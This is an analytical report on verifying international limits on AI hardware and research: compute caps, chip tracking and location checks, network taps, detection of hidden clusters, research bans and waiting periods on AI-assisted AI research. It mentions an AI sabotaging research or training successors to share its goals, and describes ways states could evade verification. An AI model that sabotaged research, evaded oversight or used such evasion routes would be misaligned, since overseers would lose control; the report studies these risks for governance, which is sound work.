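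The authors estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The authors think the fourfold figure is too high, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. They also expect each point to raise productivity more as models improve.

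The conclusion depends heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, but they also list Epoch AI's tenfold estimate. At tenfold, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. They could just as possibly be wrong in the other direction, because the returns are lower and the threshold is higher if research input is growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI says the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

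Evidence shows that AI laboratories are automating their research quickly, though most of it comes from the laboratories themselves. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That share doesn't measure how fast research is moving, because the remaining 74% can still be a bottleneck. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress, measured in a single run, levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human work kept producing gains for longer.

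Fixed training compute might also limit what their discoveries are worth. Cunningham and colleagues contrast two extreme formulas for capability, where T is training compute:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms always help in the first case, but in the second they help only until A reaches T, after which further improvement requires more compute. Past progress looks partly like the second case, but perhaps only because researchers expected to have more compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues leave open whether a lasting limit would lead people or AI systems to look for methods that suit small runs, and a cap would be the first real test of this.

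### Years or decades

The table again covers a model that needs 500 times the permitted compute, with progress starting at threefold a year. The calculations assume that people do the research, that compute has two thirds of the weight in research input, and that σ = 1.

| What happens to research input after the cap | Years to a 500-fold gain, λ = β = 1 | Years to a 500-fold gain, λ = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
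| Triples every year, as before | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Grows at half that rate (1.7-fold a year) | 10 | 9 |
| Compute frozen, staff grow 10% a year | 86 | 30 |
| Compute and staff both frozen | 454 | 39 |

A cap on the size of training runs gives a delay of a few years (in or near the top row), because companies can keep buying chips for experiments. Delays of decades require a limit on the hardware itself, low enough that total experiment compute stops growing. Cutting that compute would lengthen the delay further. If companies kept a tenth of it, research at λ = 1 would run at about a fifth of its former pace. The delay would be shorter if algorithms were improving faster when the freeze began. At sixtyfold a year, the 39 years in the last row would shrink to about 10.

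The long delays also depend on the limit arriving before AI systems can do most AI research. An early limit stops companies from simply training a much larger model to produce such a system. Once these systems exist, they need only inference hardware to keep working. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute for the equivalent of at least two million researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. If the limit comes too late, a delay of decades could shrink to 15 years if experiments remain as tight a bottleneck as in Davidson's example, or to 17 months if they don't limit research at all.

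*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research as a feedback loop and finds that it can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. A government that waits to see progress speed up before limiting hardware could therefore lose most of the time the limit would have gained.

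## Verifying a hardware limit as the hardware needed shrinks

Governments that agree to limit AI hardware will each want proof that the others are complying. Inspectors have to locate the chips, confirm what they are doing and search for undeclared sites. This gets harder as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a violation.

### How fast the target shrinks

Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 H100s a full year to train today (another invented figure). If efficiency triples every year, then after t years the same one-year run needs

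100,000 / 3^t

If the hardware needed falls threefold each year, a dangerous cluster of 100,000 H100s today shrinks to about 11,000 after two years, 410 after five and fewer than two after ten. The Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues mention uses about 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling. At that rate, the dangerous cluster draws 125 megawatts today, half a megawatt after five years and about as much as an electric kettle after ten.

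The table gives the time until a cluster of a given size can finish the run in a year. Sixteen H100s is the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Power | Years at threefold progress | Years at sixfold | Years at sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12.5 MW | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 MW | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 128 | 160 kW | 6.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
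| 16 | 20 kW | 8.0 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1.25 kW | 10.5 | 6.4 | 2.8 |

The projections in the last rows may never come true, because a hardware limit would slow research and end the gains that depend on ever larger training runs. If the number of researchers and the compute for experiments stayed fixed, the research equation in the previous section would give a 12-fold gain in ten years at β = 1, and the run would still need about 8,300 H100s. At β = 0.5, the gain would be 42-fold and the run would need about 2,400.

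Memory is another obstacle to training on very few chips. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing one copy takes about 13 of them, and training needs memory for more than the weights. That number could fall, since a better algorithm might fit the same capability into a much smaller network. But a two-chip run would require both a huge fall in computation and a large fall in model size.

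Inspectors should therefore expect to be looking for hundreds or thousands of chips within a decade, and possibly far fewer if AI systems take over the research.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searching for secret data centres. A hidden building may be hard to detect, and several buildings can increasingly work together as one, but the chips all come from a narrow supply chain. Inspectors would first locate every chip using owners' declarations, site visits and factory records. After that, they would only have to make sure that none went missing.

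Tracking new chips looks manageable. Ansari cites a 2023 count of fewer than two dozen facilities that can make advanced chips. A registry could give each chip an identifier and track it from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari rates such a registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Analysts can already use customs data to spot chips moving through suspicious third countries.

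Chips already sold are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. According to the survey, investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would be enough for ten of the dangerous clusters in today's example. If the hardware needed for such a cluster fell threefold each year, the same chips would be enough for about 2,400 of them after five years.

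Smuggling explains part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting cover nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of what went undetected.

Governments may also make verification harder. Barnett warns that a state expecting a worldwide ban could stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let anyone count the chips in its military data centres. Even an honest state would then struggle to convince its rivals that it had declared all its chips.

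### Confirming where the chips are

The simplest method is to send inspectors, who count the chips, install cameras and come back to check that nothing has moved. Ansari rates inspections as deployable now, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring on their own.

A regulator can also check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because congestion can delay any message. With several dozen servers around the world, a regulator could tell roughly which region a chip is in without learning its exact address. Ansari cites an estimate that such a network would cost less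 than $1 million over several years.

The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it from the chip can have another device answer in the chip's place. Ansari considers software-based timing available in the near term, but thinks a version that strongly resists tampering still needs research. Barnett adds that the mechanism has to be always on, so that a chip stops working if it fails to prove its location. Otherwise an owner could switch the reporting off.

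American interest in location checks comes mainly from concern about chip smuggling, the problem addressed in *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way of telling whether exported chips have reached a forbidden destination. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including location signals and periodic audits.

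Accounts differ on whether the industry can track its chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

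The bill is close to becoming law. The Senate put it into the annual defence bill along with two related measures, which the Trump administration had not endorsed as of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). One of the two, the Match Act, would compel American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. In early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include all three in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the package.

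The Chip Security Act would only partly help verify a hardware limit. It covers chips that go abroad, while most AI chips are in American data centres, so China could not use it to check American compliance. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that a "periodic" audit need not be unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can move the chips first. An arms-control inspector would therefore want to visit at short notice.

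### Confirming what the chips are doing

A chip's location doesn't reveal whether it is training a model or running one for customers. Electricity readings help a little, because a large training run draws high power for a long time, but other work, such as climate simulation, does too. Classifiers that combine power, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those results come from data centres whose owners weren't trying to disguise anything, and Ansari found no systematic test against owners who were. The United Nations policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of compute between training and inference among what inspectors could verify now or soon. That seems reasonable for a cooperative company but optimistic for a hostile state.

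A stricter approach is compute accounting. The owner logs everything the chips do, inspectors check the log, and the owner shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 H100s at 50% utilisation performs about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the owner has to account for at least 99.4% of that. If governments cut the limit to a third of its previous level each year to keep pace with algorithmic progress, the owner has to account for 99.997% after five years.

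To check the log, inspectors need evidence that the owner can't rewrite afterwards. A hash, which is a short code calculated from a piece of data, provides this because any change to the data produces a different code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting taps to every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds a second stage, in which a random sample of the recorded work is checked in an isolated computing environment, for example by running it again and comparing the results.

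Random sampling makes this affordable. If a fraction f of the records is false and an auditor checks n of them, the chance of missing every false one is

(1 − f)^n

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks leave about a 5% chance of missing the violation. If each record covers the same amount of compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a violation 243-fold in five years, false records become 243 times rarer. The auditor then needs about 730,000 checks for the same confidence. That may still be a small share of the records at a big site, but the rest of the system can tolerate far fewer errors.

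In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping a data centre's outside connections would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost. Traffic inside the building is much heavier, and tapping it would probably have to start small and expand in phases.

The complete system is still at the prototype stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. According to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source test version of a tap, Amodo has graded the 17 engineering projects the approach requires and rated four as active, six as not started and seven as not on track.

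Governments could also refit data centres to suit inference but not training. Chips training a model together exchange huge updates, while chips serving customers mostly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and severely restricting the links out of it. They expect this to require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, which makes it one of the more attractive options. However, developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. After about six years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, a group of 128 chips could also finish the dangerous run in a year without any outside link.

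The most ambitious proposals put the monitor on the chip. One design would count operations and stop the chip when it had used up an allowance. Another, called FlexHEG, adds a secure processor that monitors everything going into and out of the AI chip. The processor sits in a sealed case and erases its secrets if someone breaks in. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari reported that there were still no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

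Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to reach users, for a total of five and a half to eight years. At threefold annual progress, the dangerous run would need only about 240 H100s after five and a half years and 15 after eight. Fifteen is below the treaty's limit for unmonitored hardware, so if the rollout took eight years, the run would no longer need monitored hardware by the time enough of the new chips were in use.

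If states trust none of these methods, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Inspectors can do this with today's tools, but people would have to give up everything they were using the chips for.

### Looking for undeclared sites

A site with 100,000 H100s needs an industrial power supply and heavy cooling. Satellites can photograph the construction, and infrared cameras can pick up the heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images, alongside other methods, as an independent check on what companies publish. A site with 410 H100s draws half a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

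*How to Catch a GPU* considers hidden sites of between 100 and 100,000 H100-equivalents and several kinds of access that searchers might have, including flights over the territory and help from electricity companies. It concludes that a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but that searchers could not completely rule one out if a state was hiding it. Even if a search finds nothing, supply-chain records limit how large a hidden cluster could be, because it can't contain more chips than are missing from the records. With about a million missing, that limit is too high to be very reassuring.

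Training can also be spread over many small sites. MIRI's draft treaty prohibits this, but its original registration rule was based on computing power and connection speed, and small, slowly connected sites could stay below both limits. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also requiring registration for any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret network capable of frontier-scale training and force it to use five times as many sites.

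Detection would then depend heavily on people. MIRI estimates that such a network would require tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians to set it up and maintain it. Any technician could report their site, and the treaty would protect and reward those who did. A surprise inspection of one site might also turn up evidence that leads to the others. MIRI thinks a network of that size is highly unlikely to stay secret.

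The argument is convincing for tens of thousands of sites, but it gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a network that takes 20,000 sites today would take about 80 after five years, and far fewer people would be able to reveal it. Whistleblowers and interviews would still be valuable, and Scher and Thiergart rate both as likely to be effective. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic and assigning the search to intelligence agencies, though he warns that a competent adversary could defeat the traffic checks.

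### How much China could divert

In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and nobody builds AI far beyond human ability until 2040. The group's 80% interval for how much of the world's AI compute a covert Chinese project could acquire by the start of such a deal is 0.1% to 1.4%. The group assumes that China begins diverting chips a year beforehand and does it competently, that the United States carries out the plan's tracking policies competently, and that the Americans never get unambiguous evidence of the violation.

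Those small percentages still amount to many chips. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The covert project has about 500,000 in the version the group wrote out in detail. Even 200,000 would be enough for two of the dangerous runs in the example, before algorithms improve.

AI Futures Project still expects the covert project to progress slowly. The group regards compute as a key driver of progress, and about half of the world's compute in the scenario goes to AI research and development, roughly 200 times what the covert project has. It also thinks, with less confidence, that a project of that size would very likely be discovered later.

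One objection is that the plan heavily restricts algorithmic progress, partly to leave less for a covert project to copy. If research stayed open, the project could read about each new method and use its own chips mainly for training. The estimate of how many chips China could hide would still apply, but the conclusion that the project would progress slowly mostly would not.

The assumptions about timing and American competence are also doubtful. A state that foresaw a deal three years ahead could start diverting chips then. Documented smuggling alone, at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, exceeds the bottom of the range. China might declare those chips when a deal began, but if it left some out, the United States would have trouble proving it.

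Other critics think the estimate makes covert projects look too dangerous, because a hidden project can't easily replace chips that fail. Even if it built a stronger AI system, it would still need visible factories or weapons to turn that into power over other countries. That need is reassuring if the danger comes from industrial or military strength, but less so if the AI system could do serious damage through computer networks or if its makers lost control of it. AI Futures Project says that its members had differing intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

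The estimate also covers only China. As a treaty partner, China would want the same estimate for the United States, which has far more chips to divert.

### When control through compute becomes infeasible

Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes several ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI through hardware, but doesn't give a date by which this would happen. Too many chips could end up where nobody can track them, or chipmaking could spread to more countries. Training could work well across small, unmonitored clusters, or algorithms could improve until one such cluster is enough. Any of these could make the others worse, since a few thousand missing chips matter more when training needs only a few hundred.

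Once someone had created a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch every cluster able to run it, however small. Barnett includes in this category a model that could automate AI research. The weights would fit on a few hard drives, and training normally leaves many copies on different machines. The owner has no known way to prove to another country that it has deleted them all. For such a model, control fails well before the hardware needed for training falls to 16 H100s.

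Barnett thinks states could recover from some of these failures, such as a period of unreliable monitoring or a major power's refusal of inspections. But widely scattered chips would be difficult to bring back under control, and a dangerous model would be almost impossible to withdraw. He also thinks nobody would recognise the point of no return in advance, because researchers can't say how many untracked chips are too many or predict a model's abilities before it is trained. He therefore wants governments to act early, even if they haven't decided to restrain AI.

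He first recommends finding the existing chips, at home and abroad, and putting location mechanisms on the next generation. Governments should discourage sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing time, which keeps the hardware in a few large buildings. They should also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. Research on monitoring needs public money or a legal mandate, because today's prototypes have to be developed until they can withstand attack by a state.

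Governments would also need to know how capable the models are. Barnett suggests mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps permanent inspectors at AI companies, like those at American nuclear plants. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their major data centres are. These measures would not halt AI development themselves, but would give governments the means to halt it later. Most of them have to start years before governments need them.

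The Match Act and the Chip Security Act would each carry out a small part of this programme, but neither deals with chips already in the United States.

### Privacy, commercial secrets and concentrated power

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the claim by critics of AI Futures Project's plan that chip tracking is a "global panopticon". It complains that people in Silicon Valley tend to think only a world dictatorship could enforce ordinary regulation. The defence is fair as long as a violation takes thousands of chips. Hardly any private individuals own more than 16 H100s, so few would have to register anything, and inspectors can count chips in a data centre without reading anyone's messages.

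The objection gets stronger as a dangerous run needs less hardware. If 16 chips became enough, governments would have to lower the limit and register universities, small companies and eventually people with powerful home computers. Checking what the chips were doing would also be more intrusive than counting them, because the recorded traffic includes customers' questions and the answers.

That traffic also contains companies' secrets. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which describes the same system of taps and sampling as MIRI's overview, proposes giving the inspecting side only signed hashes. The company would keep the data and enter a random sample of it into a secure environment that releases only an answer in an agreed format. This protects large files well because a slow leak would take a very long time to release a whole model. Algorithms are less protected, since a valuable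 method may take only a page to describe.

The same problem is harder at military sites. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. He doubts that today's leaders would agree to similar monitoring for AI, but thinks they might if they saw no other way to avoid a catastrophic race.

Some measures that make verification easier also concentrate control over computing. Moving chips into a few large data centres makes them easier to inspect, but it also makes everyone else dependent on the companies that own the data centres. Chips that need a regularly renewed licence would go further, since whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's computing. Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. Some proposals would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable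 a chip, but nobody has worked out in detail how they would share that power.

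## Options between free research and banned research

A government that limits hardware has options between leaving algorithmic research alone and banning it. It could let people publish everything but forbid them to use some methods, or leave human researchers free but restrict how much AI systems help them. Both compromises respond to arguments about an outright ban. MIRI's draft treaty contains a detailed version of such a ban.

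### What MIRI would restrict

Articles VIII and IX of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* deal with research. They restrict work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) or make the treaty harder to verify. The draft names four kinds:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities or greatly reduce the compute it needs
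- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the treaty's FLOP limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The proposed treaty would cover research into training methods, including post-training, and into better ways of running a finished model. It would also cover chip design, partly because efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. Members could later add other approaches to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain.

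Research on particular applications stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues give medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and self-driving cars as examples.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide which research to restrict and class it as either Controlled or Banned. Researchers could continue Controlled work if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Nobody could do Banned work, and member countries could not fund, teach, publish or host it. The division could revise these decisions as the field changed.

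Checking compliance would depend mainly on keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in reports on six leading models. After allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, monitor where they work, and place auditors in organisations such as former AI laboratories. Anyone who made a restricted discovery by accident could report it securely, and whistleblowers and their families would get asylum.

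Governments could also pay researchers to work on something else. The draft cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

Inspectors would also check any training run large enough to need approval, to confirm that the developer used only permitted methods, perhaps from a whitelist. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

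### Why its authors think a hardware cap would fail

MIRI's case rests partly on the erosion described earlier, which would eventually require inspectors to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring would be wrong even if it were possible. A single invention on the scale of the Transformer could also undo years of planning with little warning.

They also worry that someone could find a route to advanced AI other than today's large neural networks, and that it might need far less compute. They point out that people learn from much less data than current AI systems do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

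The argument that gradual algorithmic progress erodes hardware limits is weaker under a strict hardware freeze, because a shortage of chips for experiments would itself slow research. But MIRI's treaty wouldn't impose such a freeze. Chip factories would keep running, and two thirds of the innovations on Barnett's list would have needed no approval, so the research ban would restrict research that the treaty's hardware rules would allow. Sudden inventions and new approaches to AI threaten any hardware limit, including a strict freeze.

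A research ban is also hardest to enforce against new approaches. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but concede that an alternative approach might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

### The case for leaving research free

Safety research and capability research overlap a great deal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and became a standard step in making chatbots useful, so a Research Controls division would have had trouble classifying it. Critics of a pause argue that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, achieved little before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 because researchers had no general-purpose system to study. On this view, holding back capabilities could also hold back the safety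 work that a pause is meant to allow time for.

Under MIRI's treaty, people could keep using existing models, so researchers would at least be better equipped than they were before 2020. But Scher and colleagues themselves expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, which researchers couldn't study directly if nobody was allowed to build them.

A ban on research would also be hard to enforce, because ideas are much easier to copy and hide than chips. It would give researchers a reason to keep their findings secret, so a regulator would know less about how long its hardware limit would stay effective.

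Scher and colleagues reply that most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", so stopping funding and publication would discourage most of them, even if a few continued in secret. They also point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that prohibited certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

An imperfect ban on algorithmic research could still be useful. If it reduced algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a compute cap with a 500-fold margin would last about 15 years instead of 5.7. The ban would do much less against a government that kept its own secret research team.

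A ban would also sacrifice benefits of open research. Other scientists can repeat published work and find its mistakes, and more efficient methods let universities and hospitals train models they couldn't otherwise afford. MIRI's exemption for applications would preserve some of these benefits, but people working on those applications would not get new general methods.

Finally, governments could keep a system for tracking researchers after it is no longer needed, or use it for a worse purpose. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse parts of their treaty, but argue that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

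### Nuclear secrets and encryption code

American law has a precedent for restricting research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material "restricted data" by default. Such information is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government document, and it stays secret until officials release it. Scher and colleagues would give their Research Controls division a similar job.

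It is unsettled whether that doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article for about six months. The government then dropped the case because similar information had come out elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

The nuclear analogy is legally uncertain, but its bigger weakness is that secrecy would be harder to achieve for AI than it was for the bomb, and would also matter more. It would be harder because most knowledge of how to build a bomb in 1946 had come from a secret government project, while much of what people know about AI is in public papers and the rest is spread across private companies in several countries. It would matter more because a bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, and a better design reduces the amount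 needed only so far. Chips play a similar role under a hardware limit, but nobody has found the point at which better algorithms stop reducing the number required.

The other precedent is the export controls on encryption software, which the State Department enforced under its arms regulations until 1996. Scher and colleagues list those regulations among the existing legal frameworks that could contain AI research. But in 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after officials told him he needed a licence to publish the code of an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled the following year that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment.

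In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no adequate way to challenge decisions in court. A Research Controls division that could redefine restricted research at will would face the same objection in the United States.

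However, the case didn't settle the law. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. The stakes were also different, since encryption protects ordinary people's messages and the government mainly feared losing its ability to read foreign ones. A judge might accept a narrower rule, with firm deadlines and prompt appeals, if publishing a method would let many people build a catastrophically dangerous model.

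Bernstein's case was also about publishing code, so it offers little guidance on whether the government may stop someone from running that code on 10,000 chips. A law that lets people describe a training method but forbids them to train with it would probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing the method.

### Publishing everything but restricting its use

Plan A, AI Futures Project's proposal for an American–Chinese deal to slow AI development, includes what the group calls "total research transparency". The two countries would let each other see all their AI research. They would discuss any research that worried either of them and might agree to ban it.

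Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains and assesses one such option in Planned Obsolescence. Under it, everyone could see roughly whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and the designs of new networks. Anyone could also run any experiment that a researcher can run. Model weights would stay secure, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data.

Transparency might not slow research until governments started banning methods. A company would have less reason to pay for discoveries that its competitors could use immediately, but slower companies would catch up faster by copying the leaders. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

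Cotra supports the idea because she has seen how limited outside evaluators' questions are now. She ran a METR project that asked several AI companies about the risk of losing control of their systems. The evaluators had to justify in advance why each piece of information they wanted to publish was relevant to that risk. They could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, because they already knew to worry about that, but they couldn't ask for a detailed description of a company's training process, which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of.

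The answers came back through lawyers and communications staff, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without having the blueprints.

She expects that full access would help scientists agree much sooner on which practices are dangerous. Checking whether a company followed a rule would then be almost trivial, because people could look at what it did. Researchers at competing companies would be especially useful, since they understand the work and have a motive to report violations. The rules could also be less exact. For example, many companies have said they don't want to put "too much training pressure" on the reasoning their models write out. Outsiders can't enforce such a vague promise today, but they could if they saw the training.

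Cotra acknowledges that this would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is more likely, but even that has run into problems. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-level access, but thezvi reports that they aren't fully providing it, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

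Transparency would also require inspectors to confirm that nobody was training with a banned method and that the public record contained all the research. MIRI's whitelist could help them detect banned methods at declared sites, where they can compare the code with the list, but not at hidden sites. The people running a hidden site could also read exactly how a banned method works in the public record.

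This compromise therefore depends heavily on the hardware limit. Most people cannot use a published method while a dangerous training run still takes thousands of chips. Once 16 H100s are enough, anyone who can afford them can use the method, and no government can undo its publication.

### Limiting how much AI systems help

Another compromise lets people study and publish anything but restricts the AI systems that assist them. It targets the feedback loop from automated AI research, which in the earlier examples could shorten a delay of decades to as little as 17 months.

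AI Futures Project suggests that companies should not use a model to conduct or assist AI research until nine months after it finishes training. Human researchers could carry on as before, with help from older models, and companies could sell their newest models to the public immediately. The public would then probably get a new model before its developer could use it for research, instead of the developer using it first in secret.

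The rule would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. It would have little effect while AI contributes little to research, but a much larger one if AI starts to drive rapid progress. AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that such rapid progress will happen, since they would expect the rule to burden them very little.

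Dario Amodei made a similar proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. But he wants the law to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

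He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule for its own models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company can still use a new model for alignment and security work during that period, and that it may extend the period over time. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment.

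The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic from the start of full self-improvement to a system it could no longer stop. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the rule would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days. The table applies the same calculation to the longer periods.

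Its last column uses the 17-month example, in which each doubling of algorithmic efficiency comes faster than the one before. It shows how many doublings would happen with no rule during one waiting period at the end of those 17 months.

| Waiting period | Proposed or applied by | Most time added over six generations | Doublings within one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, for itself | 84 days | about 1 |
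| 60 days | Amodei, lower figure | 1 year | about 3 |
| 90 days | Amodei, upper figure | 1.5 years | about 4 |
| 9 months | AI Futures Project | 4.5 years | about 7 |

Under a nine-month rule, the AI systems doing the research at the end of that example would date from about seven doublings earlier, so recent gains couldn't contribute to the next ones. A 14-day rule would hold back only about one doubling, so most of the feedback loop would remain. Every added time in the table is an upper limit, because researchers would keep working with older models and could save ideas to try when the wait ended.

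The effect today is smaller still. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, though Diario TI notes that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. If AI help exactly doubled the pace and a waiting period removed all of that help, a 14-day wait would delay progress by seven days and a 90-day wait by 45. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could still use the previous model.

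The amount of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to what a waiting period would achieve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but METR's figure for progress is much lower.

### Checking which model did the work

To enforce any of these waiting periods, an auditor has to know which model a company used and for what. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn, with some practice, to recognise AI research from a model's activity. Scher and colleagues are less confident. They say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research, and they don't know how hard the second would be.

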